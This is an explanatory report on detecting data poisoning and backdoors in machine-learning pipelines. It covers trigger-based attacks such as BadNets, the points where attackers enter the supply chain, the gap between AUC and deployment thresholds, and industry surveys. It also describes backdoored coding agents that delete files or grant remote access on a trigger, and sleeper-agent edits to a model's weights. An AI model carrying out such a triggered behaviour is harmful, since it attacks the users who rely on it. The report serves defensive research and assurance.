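# Does research on detecting backdoors and poisoned data give assurance for industrial machine learning pipelines?

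## What are data poisoning and backdoors, and what would count as assurance?

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone alters or adds to the data a machine learning model learns from, so that the finished model misbehaves. A backdoor is hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, such as a sticker on a road sign or an odd phrase in an email. Attackers usually plant backdoors by poisoning the training data, but an attacker who can edit the model directly doesn't need to. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that wrote signatures for detecting computer worms. Backdoor poisoning of neural networks first appeared in 2017.

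A model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program gives the model an example, measures how far the output is from the correct answer (the label), and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times over the whole training set. The rule for recognising a stop sign comes from this process rather than from an engineer. That rule is encoded in millions of parameters, where it is hard to read, and whoever supplied the examples helped determine it.

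Training models and collecting data are expensive, so companies rely on others for both. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes three common arrangements. A company may train a model from scratch on data from outside repositories, which an attacker can tamper with. It may download a pretrained base model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for the company's own task. An attacker can then tamper with the base model as well as the data. Or the company may send its data to a contractor or cloud service that returns a finished model, and that provider controls all of the training.

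Data poisoning does not always plant a backdoor. Some attackers only want to ruin the model's overall performance, and NIST notes that this damage usually shows up in standard performance measures, so ordinary testing can catch it. Others want the model to fail on a few inputs chosen beforehand. Cinà and colleagues distinguish both from backdoor poisoning, in which the attacker alters the training data and later the input to the trained model.

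### BadNets and the stop sign

In *BadNets*, the standard example, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used a dataset of 8,612 images to train a network to find and classify US traffic signs. They added copies of some training images with a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, at the bottom of the sign, and labelled the stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. A network trained on the clean data classified 90.0% of ordinary test images correctly. The backdoored network classified 89.3% correctly, but labelled 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. When the team photographed a real stop sign near their office with a Post-it note on it, the backdoored network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

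This experiment illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. The yellow square is the trigger. Clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger, is 89.3%. The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants, is 90.3%. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker controls. In a simpler experiment on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues found that 10% was enough.

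BadNets is also a dirty-label attack, because the poisoned images carry wrong labels. A person checking the data might notice a stop sign labelled as a speed limit. In a clean-label attack, every altered example keeps its correct label, so there is no wrong label to notice. Clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples, but NIST regards them as more realistic because attackers often do not control the labels. For example, anyone can submit a file to a shared malware database, but antivirus products supply the label.

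A buyer normally checks a model's accuracy on a validation set, a batch of labelled examples held back from training. If none of those images has a yellow square on it, the hidden behaviour never runs, so the test measures only clean accuracy and does not detect the backdoor. Using ten times as many images of the same sort would not change this. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, make the same point about language models that classify text.

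In the stop-sign results, the backdoor did leave a trace: accuracy on clean speed-limit signs was 88.3% in the network without the backdoor and 82.9% in the one with it. This drop isn't visible in the average accuracy. A buyer would have no backdoor-free version of the network to compare with, and so no reason to find 82.9% suspicious. When the trigger was a picture of a flower, average accuracy was even slightly higher than in the network without the backdoor, at 90.2%.

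### Where an attacker could enter

A simple industrial pipeline runs as follows:

bought or scraped data → labelling → downloaded base model → fine-tuning → compression → deployment

Compression here means shrinking the model so that it runs on cheaper hardware. The table marks where an attacker could get in, drawing on NIST's list of what an attacker may control and on the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025).

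| Stage | What an attacker could do there | Traces in the company's own training data? |
|---|---|---|
| Bought or scraped data | Add or alter examples | Yes |
| Labelling | Change labels, or let an honest labeller give altered examples their correct labels | Yes |
| Downloaded base model | Publish a backdoored model, or swap the file on its way to the user | No |
| Fine-tuning | Poison the smaller dataset, or tamper with the training code | Only if the attacker used the data |
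| Compression | Tamper with the third-party software that rewrites the parameters | No |
| Deployment | Put the trigger into a live input, or flip bits of the parameters in memory | No |

The number of ways to poison a model through its training data keeps growing. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found that training data offered to raise a model's score on a public test can be poisoned, and teams that want a better score have a strong incentive to download it.

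The base model deserves as much attention, because later stages do not reliably remove a backdoor from it. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored US sign network and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish signs. The retrained network scored 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs, against 72.7% for a network built the same way from a clean base, so a buyer choosing by accuracy would have picked the backdoored one. With the trigger present, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the clean network, which shows that part of the backdoor had survived retraining. According to Abbasi and colleagues, backdoors written directly into the parameters can also survive compression.

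Users in 2017 did not check their downloads very carefully either. Gu and colleagues looked through the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular repository of pretrained image models. They found 22 model pages with no checksum, a short fingerprint that lets users confirm that a file is the one the publisher posted. One well-liked model did not match its checksum, probably for an innocent reason, and none of the 24 comments under it mentioned the mismatch. Even a matching checksum would only have shown that the file was the publisher's, and a dishonest publisher can post a correct checksum for a backdoored model.

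### Three questions for a detector

A detector is any method that flags a training example as possibly poisoned, a model as possibly backdoored, or a live input as possibly carrying a trigger.

The checks a company can run depend on what it has. It needs the training data to scan for poisoned examples, but a company that downloads a base model seldom gets that data. To scan a model, it needs the model file or at least query access, and it can do this before release without having to work quickly. A check on live inputs must run for as long as the product is in use and keep pace with the traffic. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that nearly 60% of the defences act on a model after training, when any backdoor is already in place.

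The same detection rate means something different for each question. A detector of backdoored models with a 95% detection rate misses one backdoored model in twenty. A detector of live triggers with that rate lets through one triggered input in twenty, and an attacker may be able to keep trying. A data scan with that rate leaves a twentieth of the poison in the training set, which may still be enough to plant the backdoor. *TraceGuard* (2026), which proposes a filter for collections of captioned images, therefore measures both which examples the filter removes and what a model learns from the rest.

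### From a score to a decision

Most detectors produce a score, and somebody has to pick the threshold above which it raises an alarm. The detection rate is the share of poisoned items that score above the threshold; the other poisoned items are misses. The false alarm rate is the share of clean items that score above it. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

Papers often report AUC (area under the curve), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a detector scores a random poisoned item above a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. AUC is useful for comparing methods but much less useful for running one, as an invented example shows. Suppose a company scans a dataset with 10,000 clean examples and 100 poisoned ones, and tries three thresholds.

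| Threshold | Clean examples flagged | False alarm rate | Poisoned examples flagged | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 | 1% | 5 | 5% |
| Medium | 500 | 5% | 50 | 50% |
| Loose | 1,000 | 10% | 98 | 98% |

Joining these points with straight lines gives an AUC of 0.94, which is respectable in a paper. But a company that can review only 1% of its clean data catches just 5 of 100 poisoned examples, because a hundred clean examples that are unusual for innocent reasons score higher than nearly all the poisoned ones. Those hundred examples barely change the AUC, since they are involved in only 1% of the comparisons, but they determine how high a strict threshold must be. *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026), a study of attacks on a surgical robot, gives this reason for warning that "AUC is not a deployment figure".

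The gap also appears in measurements of detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a language model's safety training. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) found that a detector could score well overall on some kinds of attack but miss most of those attacks at the low false alarm rate used in deployment. The same gap can occur with backdoor detectors because the two measures are calculated in the same way.

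Poisoned text can defeat a filter even more thoroughly. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* tested a filter that flags text to which a small language model assigns low probability. At a false alarm rate of at most 5%, it caught 2.8% of the poisoned questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. A second filter flags examples on which the model still makes large errors after some training. Its AUC was 0.029 on one task and 0.000 on two others. An AUC near zero means that the scores separate poison from clean data almost perfectly, but the filter treats the poison as safe. Someone who knew that could reverse the filter, but a defender who does not know the attack has little basis for deciding which end of the scores to remove.

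Then there is the matter of who sets the threshold, and on what. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) sets it, in its main comparison, at the value that gives the highest accuracy on the very models under test. That treats rival methods equally, but a company cannot copy it, because it would have to know already which models were backdoored. (The same paper also tries a threshold chosen from clean models only.)

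A company could set the threshold as Liu and Zou do, by running the detector on 256 clean examples and choosing a value that about 5% of them exceed. But they set a separate threshold for each label, so for a news classifier with four topics of equal size, about three examples determine each threshold. Setting a threshold for a 1% false alarm rate would require far more clean data.

Whether a 5% false-alarm rate is tolerable depends on how many decisions a system makes. *TED-LaST* (2025), which detects triggered inputs, uses that rate and describes it as acceptable in practice. The surgical robot's monitor makes 15,850 decisions per hour of surgery, so a 5% rate would mean roughly 790 false alarms an hour.

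### What assurance means here

Assurance has a settled meaning in engineering, which the final draft of the ISO/IEC/IEEE standard *Systems and software engineering* (2025) gives as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". A claim must be a true-or-false statement about a clearly defined property. It must set limits on the property's value and on the uncertainty about that value, and state for how long and under what conditions it holds.

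For a poisoning detector, assurance requires specifying the pipeline, the attacks covered and the miss rate. Such a claim might read, "For images from this supplier, until the base model next changes, the scan misses at most 5% of examples poisoned by the attacks on this list, at poisoning rates of 0.1% or more, and flags at most 1% of clean images." Unlike "we scan our data for poisoning", this claim is specific enough for a test to prove it wrong.

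Assurance also requires quantifying the uncertainty. If a company plants 100 poisoned examples in its own data and the detector flags every one, the true miss rate could still be 3%, since a detector with that miss rate would flag all 100 about one time in twenty.

Besides evidence, ISO/IEC/IEEE asks for an argument that connects the evidence to the claim, and counts the argument as sound only if its premises are true. Suppose one premise is that every trigger is a fixed patch in a fixed place. If the attacker uses a different kind of trigger, the measured miss rate is still correct for such patches but no longer gives assurance. Liu and Zou are careful to limit their main results to attackers who do not design around the detector, and they offer no guarantee against those who do.

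A good benchmark score is evidence of this kind. It measures how a detector performs on the data and attacks used in the test, and Abad and colleagues found that the data are usually small image datasets. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025), for instance, tested a detector for poisoned image-caption pairs on 2.3 million pairs from a single collection, with triggers such as a black-and-white patch, a faint cartoon overlay and a photo filter. When *TraceGuard* ran that detector on 19 poisoned datasets of its own, the mean detection rate was 7.4%. *TraceGuard* proposes a competing detector, and its choice of datasets may have put the earlier one at a disadvantage. A company would still need to know which of these tests, if either, resembles its own pipeline, and neither paper was designed to answer that.

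## Which attacks could reach an industrial pipeline?

To judge which tests resemble its own pipeline, a company has to know what an attacker could reach there. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work on AI systems in industry. Their anonymous 43-question survey ran from April to July 2023. Just over half of the respondents had models in production. The team did not recruit people who only used products such as ChatGPT, so the answers mostly describe companies that train or fine-tune models themselves.

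Almost half of the respondents (48.1%) fine-tuned models from third parties, and only 24.3% said they used no third-party models at all. Nearly nine in ten built their systems partly with open-source code. Direct access for outsiders was much rarer, except to the inputs and outputs of the finished model:

| Part of the system | Outsiders have access | Outsiders have no access |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 6.6% | 71.6% |
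| Parameters | 7.7% | 75.5% |
| Inputs to the finished model | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| Outputs of the finished model | 49.1% | 37.0% |

Backdoor poisoning normally requires an attacker to reach both the training data and the model's inputs. Only 4.7% of respondents reported that outsiders could reach both.

The 4.7% figure understates the exposure, because a company can restrict access to its dataset and still have built it from public sources, which an attacker could tamper with before the company collects the data. Among respondents whose training data was off limits to outsiders, 47.1% used no public data and 17.4% took more than half of their data from public sources. The figure also leaves out backdoors that come with a downloaded model.

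### Where academic threat models assume too much

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker knows, wants and can change. Grosse and colleagues compared their answers with 32 backdoor papers that Cinà and colleagues reviewed. The attacker altered 10–30% of the training data in 20 of those papers and less than 10% in the other 12.

Few respondents, at most 10.7%, were in that 10–30% range. About 30% used no public data, 20.4% took less than a tenth of their data from public sources, and up to 30% took more than three tenths. Even these shares overstate how much data one attacker could usually alter, since a company's public data usually comes from many places and one attacker is unlikely to control them all. Grosse and colleagues therefore recommend studying attacks that alter less than 10% of the data.

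The data differ too. Over half of the respondents worked with examples described by 10 to 1,000 numbers, called features. Such an example could be a small black-and-white image or a row in a customer database. Collections of large photographs were uncommon. About a third (35.8%) also needed answers in real time, which rules out slow checks on live inputs.

The survey has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, and its sample leans towards Europe and North America. Grosse and colleagues point out that real exposure may be higher, since respondents could only report the routes they knew about.

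### What practitioners have seen, and why few defend

In an earlier survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four said yes, but only five of them described an attack on machine learning. Three of these attacks were evasion, which means altering an input to fool an already trained model. Two of those three involved self-driving cars, and the respondents themselves doubted that anyone had acted on purpose.

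The other two cases were poisoning. One respondent wrote vaguely of systems being retrained to give false outputs. The other described employees of a partner company who labelled training data, felt threatened by automation, and stalled or sabotaged the work. Neither respondent mentioned a trigger. The labellers needed no knowledge of machine learning. Their job gave them access to the data, so a defence that only blocks outsiders would not have stopped them.

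Of the remaining nineteen replies, nine were too vague to interpret, six described data breaches, and four described ordinary security problems such as stolen computing time. Elsewhere in the questionnaire, a respondent recalled an incident that resembled poisoning but was caused by a badly configured filter. One family of malware had become so common in the training data that the new model performed worse than the old one.

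Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, studied why companies don't defend their models. They interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers, for 80 minutes on average. Nearly half did not know about attacks on machine learning, and only one had put any defence in place. Only one had tested a model for vulnerability to these attacks before release, and none monitored running models for them.

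Some of the reasons were organisational. Projects, clients and training courses seldom required this knowledge, and nobody was clearly responsible for protecting the model. The people who collected data, trained models and handled security often worked apart. One data scientist said of a client's data, "We just get it from [the client] and then we train".

Other reasons concerned the defences themselves. Interviewees lacked the time to read research papers and had trouble reproducing their results. They wanted tools inside the software libraries they already used, but none knew of any. Some would not accept a loss of accuracy, especially in banking, where errors cost money. A detector that exists only as research code is therefore of little use to teams like these, even if it works.

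Mink and colleagues recruited through a freelancing website and did not aim for a representative sample, so they found obstacles but did not measure how common each one is. Experience also varied by industry. One interviewee who worked on military intelligence said of such attacks that "we see it all the time".

### Do real attackers need sophisticated methods?

Perhaps companies neglect these defences because attackers have easier options. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that criminals run a business and will choose the cheapest method that works, which is usually something simpler than computing gradients. In this setting, a gradient is a calculation of which small changes to an input would most alter a model's output. Researchers use gradients to design nearly invisible changes that fool a model.

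They also argue that researchers tend to attack a model on its own, while a real attacker faces a whole system. Facebook's spam defence first checks for automated behaviour, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for unusual activity, and only then checks the content of a post. A blocked attacker usually can't tell which layer caught them, which makes the trial and error that many published attacks rely on much harder.

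Apruzzese and colleagues draw their main evidence from a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector marked 9,174 pages as uncertain. The researchers went through about 4,600 of them before finding 100 that looked like deliberate attempts to fool the detector. The attackers had blurred logos, cropped images and restyled company names. These are old tricks that don't require the model's gradients, though the researchers concede that they cannot prove how any particular page was made.

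All of this evidence concerns evasion. The argument has different consequences for poisoning, which can be one of the easy options. The BadNets attack on stop signs needed a yellow square and a wrong label, but no gradients. Mink and colleagues list two real cases that were about as simple. Attackers poisoned VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, into classifying harmless files as malicious. Others poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay into posting discriminatory messages on Twitter. As Mink and colleagues describe them, neither case involved a hidden trigger.

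The economic argument suggests that a company should worry first about attackers with ordinary skills and convenient access, such as a resentful labeller or someone who can edit a public source. It does not show that the company can ignore poisoning.

Apruzzese and colleagues also show how easily researchers can misjudge the effort an attack takes. Research papers often measure that effort by counting queries. In a contest to disguise phishing pages, the winning team sent the detectors 320 queries, while the third-placed team sent 608. But the winners were two people who made their last submission on day 42, and the third-placed team was one person who had finished by day 12. The poisoning rate can mislead in the same way. Altering a tiny share of a dataset that a company keeps in-house may be harder than altering a larger share of one collected from websites that anyone can edit or buy.

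### How much poison is enough?

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) showed that outsiders could tamper with image datasets that people were using. Publishers of large image datasets often distribute a list of web addresses, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the addresses were on domains that their owners had let lapse. Anyone who bought one of these domains could change the images that later users downloaded, while the published list stayed the same. The researchers did not poison anyone's training data, and they did not show that anyone else had.

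In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of every size they tested. The larger models had trained on far more clean text, so the poisoned documents made up a smaller share of their data, but this dilution did not protect them. This was a laboratory experiment with a fairly harmless backdoor, which made the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared.

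In a collection of one million documents, 250 poisoned documents make up 0.025% of the data. In a collection of one billion, they make up 0.000025%, while the 10–30% poisoning rates common in older papers would mean at least 100 million poisoned documents. Suppose a detector with a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1% scans the billion documents. It would flag about 237 of the 250 poisoned documents, along with roughly ten million clean ones, which is too many for people to read. The company could delete everything the detector flagged, if it could spare 1% of its data, but about a dozen poisoned documents would remain. Whether a dozen is enough to plant a backdoor depends on the model and the behaviour the attacker wants.

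*The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, by the security company AISLE, makes the general claim that the number of poisoned examples matters, rather than their share of the training data. It cites a 2025 experiment in which about 20 poisoned samples among 450,000 (about 0.004%) planted a backdoor in a model that writes code. It also notes that the trigger can be a property of the input, such as its topic, its author or the software project a file belongs to, rather than a fixed phrase. Searching the training data for one strange repeated string would not find a trigger of this kind.

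### Coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that can read files and run commands on a user's computer, so a backdoor in one can do direct damage, while a backdoor in a chatbot produces bad text. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026) warned that poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's parameters) could cause such agents to run an attacker's code.

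Three of the researchers behind that Microsoft post also worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory study. The researchers fine-tuned two small open-weight models to issue a harmful command when they read a trigger while working. Depending on the version, the command deleted the user's files, leaked what the user typed, or gave the attacker remote access. The researchers then tested the models on five well-known software projects not used in training.

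| Poisoning rate | Average attack success rate on unfamiliar projects |
|---|---|
| 10% or less | 0% |
| 25% | 32.7–63.4% |
| 50% | 84.1–94.8% |

These rates are relative to the number of original clean examples. The team also added other clean examples, so poison made up a quarter of the final training set at the 50% setting. After more training to restore the models' ordinary abilities, the highest attack success rate was 96.2%.

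How the results apply to a company depends on which part of the pipeline an outsider controls. If the company downloads a finished checkpoint, the attacker may have chosen all of the training data, so needing to poison 25% or 50% of it is no obstacle. If the company buys some examples and does the fine-tuning itself, the result at 10% is more relevant and mildly reassuring. But that result covers only the attack that Syros and colleagues tried, and even at low poisoning rates the backdoor sometimes worked on tasks resembling the training data.

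The same result is a reason to be cautious about AISLE's rule. Syros and colleagues started from about 2,400 coding tasks, so a 10% rate means roughly 240 poisoned examples, close to the 250 documents that were enough in the 2025 study. Yet those 240 had no effect on unfamiliar projects. The two experiments differ in the stage of training and the planted behaviour, and issuing a precise command in a new setting is probably harder to learn than producing gibberish. So 250 is not a universal threshold, and a company can't treat either number as a safe limit.

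Ordinary testing would not reliably expose these models. They almost never issued the harmful command without the trigger. The smaller backdoored model scored 35.6% on TerminalBench-Lite, a test of work at a computer's command line, while its clean version scored 31.0%. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, the backdoored model scored 40.9% and the clean one 42.9%. The larger backdoored model scored lower than its clean version on both tests, by 4.4 points on TerminalBench-Lite and 7 on SWE-bench Verified. A careful buyer might notice, but Syros and colleagues cite other research in which fine-tuning small coding models on clean data lowered their scores by about five points, so a drop of that size could easily have a cause other than a backdoor.

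In the experiments, the backdoor carried over to unfamiliar projects only when the models mentioned the trigger in their written reasoning before they acted, which suggests that someone reading that reasoning might notice the attack.

An attacker may not need poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how the company's researchers added a backdoor to a capable agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units that make up a network. According to Microsoft, advanced AI agents can detect such edits by looking for anomalous parameter changes. That too is a laboratory result, and Kobie (2026) reported in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that the company had not yet seen attackers use the technique.

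### Malicious code is a different problem

People sometimes use "backdoored model" for two kinds of tampering that need different checks. An attacker can alter a model's weights (its parameters) or the code that comes with it (The Hacker News, 2026). Some model file formats can hold code that runs when a user opens the file. If that code is malicious, it can steal passwords before the model produces any output, even if the weights are sound. A backdoor in the weights consists only of ordinary-looking numbers. File scanning can catch known malicious code, but it doesn't test how the weights will make the model behave.

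The difference matters when counting incidents, because attackers have used malicious code against people who work with AI. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (October 2026) describes a real case in which a fake code editor add-on used the name of a popular coding agent and gave the attacker lasting remote access to the user's machine. Also in 2026, Microsoft closed more than 70 of its own online code repositories after hackers planted malware in them. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users*, the malware stole login details when people opened the code in AI coding tools.

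Both attacks reached AI developers through the places where they get their software, and a poisoned dataset or checkpoint could arrive the same way. But the "backdoor" in the fake add-on was ordinary software, and even a perfect detector of poisoned data or backdoored weights would have missed both attacks. The attacks also support the argument of Apruzzese and colleagues: an attacker who can steal a developer's login details directly has less reason to spend weeks training a model to do it.

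### Why few known cases tell us little

Poisoning attacks may be rare, but the small number of publicly known cases is weak evidence of this, because a backdoor attack probably has a very small chance of becoming public. Even when a trigger activates a backdoor, the result may look like an ordinary model error. The practitioners who reported incidents to Grosse and colleagues could not always tell an attack from a fault, and none of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed was monitoring for attacks. Companies that do find an attack may choose not to disclose it.

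Suppose attackers had planted fifty backdoors in some industry, and each had a 1% chance of becoming public. The chance of hearing about none of them would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. With no attacks, it would be 100%. Hearing about none is therefore only about 1.65 times as likely with no attacks as with fifty, which is weak evidence that there were no attacks. If companies looked hard enough to give each backdoor a 10% chance of becoming public, hearing about none would be about 190 times as likely with no attacks as with fifty.

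## How do detectors find poisoned examples in data?

Few backdoors are likely to be noticed unless a company searches for them, and the earliest place to search is the training data. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested whether people could find poisoned examples by looking through the data. They had 48 workers from data-labelling companies each inspect 1,000 small photographs, 10% of which were poisoned. The workers missed roughly one in ten poisoned images when the attack had changed the labels, but more than 86% when it had changed only the images, which is hardly better than guessing.

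Simple statistics on the raw data are not very good at finding poisoned examples, so most detectors examine how a trained network processes each example. In an image classifier, each layer turns the image into a new list of numbers. The list from one of the last layers, called the image's representation, summarises the features that the network uses to choose a label. Training tends to amplify a trigger because it predicts the attacker's label very well. As a result, poisoned examples that look ordinary to a person can have unusual representations.

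### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned this observation into a procedure:

1. Train a network on the whole dataset, including any poison.
2. Take all the examples with one label and record the representation R(x) of each.
3. Centre them by subtracting the class average, R̄.
4. Find the direction v along which the centred representations vary most. In linear algebra, v is the top right singular vector of the matrix that has the centred representations as its rows.
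5. Give each example the score **[(R(x) − R̄) · v]²**, the square of its distance from the average along that direction.
6. Remove the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the largest number that could be poisoned.
7. Do the same for every other label, then retrain the network from scratch.

Suppose a class has eight images, two of them poisoned, and each representation has only two numbers.

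| Image | Representation | After centring | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean 1 | (0, 2) | (−3, 0) | 9 |
| Clean 2 | (1, 3) | (−2, 1) | 4 |
| Clean 3 | (1, 1) | (−2, −1) | 4 |
| Clean 4 | (1, 2) | (−2, 0) | 4 |
| Clean 5 | (2, 3) | (−1, 1) | 1 |
| Clean 6 | (2, 1) | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| Poisoned 1 | (8, 2) | (5, 0) | 25 |
| Poisoned 2 | (9, 2) | (6, 0) | 36 |

The class average is (3, 2). The images vary much more in the first number than in the second, so v is (1, 0), and each image's score is the square of its first centred number. If the company assumes that at most two images are poisoned, it removes three: both poisoned ones and Clean 1.

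The method fails if the clean images differ too much from one another. If a difference in lighting changed every 1 and −1 in the second centred number to 5 and −5, the direction of greatest variation would become (0, 1), both poisoned images would score zero, and the company would remove three clean images.

Tran and colleagues proved a condition under which this cannot happen. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, and let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of both the clean and poisoned groups in any direction. If the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε, some threshold keeps both the miss rate and the false alarm rate below ε. Rarer poison therefore has to stand out more for the guarantee to hold. The averages must be about 11σ apart when 5% of the class is poisoned, and about 77σ apart when 0.1% is. The method can work with smaller gaps, since Tran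 and colleagues did not try to find the smallest sufficient one.

The experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes, and added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class. The procedure usually removed all but a few of them. In the worst of the main results, it left 57 of 250, which was still too few to keep the backdoor working. The attack success rate fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% for a network trained on clean data.

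The procedure also removes a lot of clean data, because the company does not know which class the attacker chose. To allow for 250 poisoned images, the company has to remove 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in all, of which at least 3,500 are clean.

### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, also train a network on the suspect data and collect representations for each label. They compress each representation to ten numbers, then sort the examples into two clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm. Real speed-limit signs should land in one cluster, and stop signs mislabelled as speed limits should land in the other.

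K-means always returns two clusters, even from clean data, so the defender still has to decide whether either one is poisoned. One clue is an uneven split, since poisoned classes often split 85 to 15, while clean classes split no more unevenly than 70 to 30. Clear separation between the clusters is another clue, although some poisoned classes scored no higher on this than clean ones. Chen and colleagues had the most success by retraining the network without the suspicious cluster, then using it to classify the excluded examples. If the new network labels most of the excluded "speed limits" as stop signs, they are probably poisoned.

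The method was almost perfectly accurate on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews. It also lets a person check a summary of each cluster, which is easier than checking single examples. The poisoned film reviews were positive reviews labelled as negative, each ending in an invented signature. The summary of the smaller cluster's vocabulary listed that signature next to "good" and "fun", which are unexpected words in negative reviews. But poison made up 10–33% of the affected classes in these tests, far more than an attacker could usually supply to the companies that Grosse and colleagues surveyed.

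### Meta-Sift

Some other detectors need a set of trusted clean examples to compare against, and even slight contamination of that set can make them fail. Zeng and colleagues tested one that looks for unusual frequency patterns in images. Its detection rate was 99.95% with 100 clean images for comparison, but fell to 3.11% when one of the 100 was poisoned.

Meta-Sift searches for examples that are almost certainly clean. It assumes that a model trained only on clean data will make large errors on poisoned data, so it tries to split the dataset so that a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other. Trying every split would take far too long, so Meta-Sift gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights and the model together during a short training run. It repeats this several times and scores copies of the images that have been randomly cropped, rotated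 and blurred. It then averages the weights and keeps the highest-weighted examples in each class.

In all twelve attack settings on CIFAR-10, the 1,000 images that Meta-Sift selected were clean. They worked almost as well as a trusted set. Using them, the frequency detector caught 88.5% of images poisoned in the style of BadNets, compared with 89.3% using a set known to be clean and 44.9% using images picked at random from the poisoned data. Zeng and colleagues also tried and failed to disguise poisoned images so that Meta-Sift would select them. But the selection is reliable only up to about 5% of a dataset, so the other 95% still needs checking. That 5% is enough to calibrate another detector but too little to train a good model on.

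### STRIP

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) checks live inputs instead of training data. Many triggers are useful to attackers because they work on any image, and the method uses this property to detect them. If someone blends photographs of a stop sign and a different sign, a clean classifier's answer should depend on which sign was added. If the stop sign carries a trigger, a backdoored classifier will usually give the attacker's label regardless of which sign was added.

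STRIP blends the incoming image with N clean images, runs the model on each blend, and averages the entropy, a measure of how uncertain the predictions are:

**H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ pₙᵢ log₂ pₙᵢ**

Here pₙᵢ is the probability the model gives to label i for blend n. H is 0 if the model is certain about every blend, and about 3.3 if it always spreads its probability evenly over ten labels. A value below the threshold raises an alarm, and the company can set the threshold using only clean inputs.

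With 100 blends per image and a false alarm rate of 1%, STRIP missed none of 2,000 triggered images on CIFAR-10 or on traffic signs. Its highest miss rate at that setting was 1.85%, on handwritten digits. Ten blends were enough for the traffic signs and added about 6 milliseconds to a 4.6-millisecond prediction. STRIP is weaker against triggers that work only on certain kinds of image. Gao and colleagues concede that a defender would probably need examples of the triggered images to catch such a trigger, and defenders seldom have any.

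### What the methods assume about the data

| Method | Needs labels? | Needs trusted clean examples? | Assumption about the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Yes | No | Poison separates from clean data, and its maximum amount is known |
| Activation clustering | Yes | No, but they help to set a threshold | Poison forms its own cluster and is a minority of the class |
| Meta-Sift | Yes | No | Poison is a minority of each class, and a model trained on clean data predicts it badly |
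| STRIP | No | Yes | The trigger works on almost any input |

These assumptions are reasonable for a fixed, carefully labelled collection like CIFAR-10. Data scraped from the web usually has no trusted subset, and its poisoning rate is unknown. Guessing too low a rate leaves poisoned examples in the data, and guessing too high a rate removes good ones unnecessarily. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies spectral signatures to models of computer code and reports a 100% attack success rate from poisoning 1% of the data. A company that assumed a 10% poisoning rate would delete 15% of its data to remove that 1%.

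Unlabelled data, such as the text used to train language models, has no classes to centre separately. A company could treat all the data as one class, but the direction of greatest variation would then probably reflect topic or language rather than poison. When Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one class called "pets", their method still removed nearly all the poison, but a large web crawl is much more varied than that class.

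The problem with weak labels, which come from hashtags, captions or automatic rules, is honest mistakes. A photograph of a cat carelessly tagged "dog" looks much like a dirty-label attack. Meta-Sift is designed to avoid wrong labels whatever their cause, so it can help a company choose a clean subset but not distinguish an attack from careless tagging.

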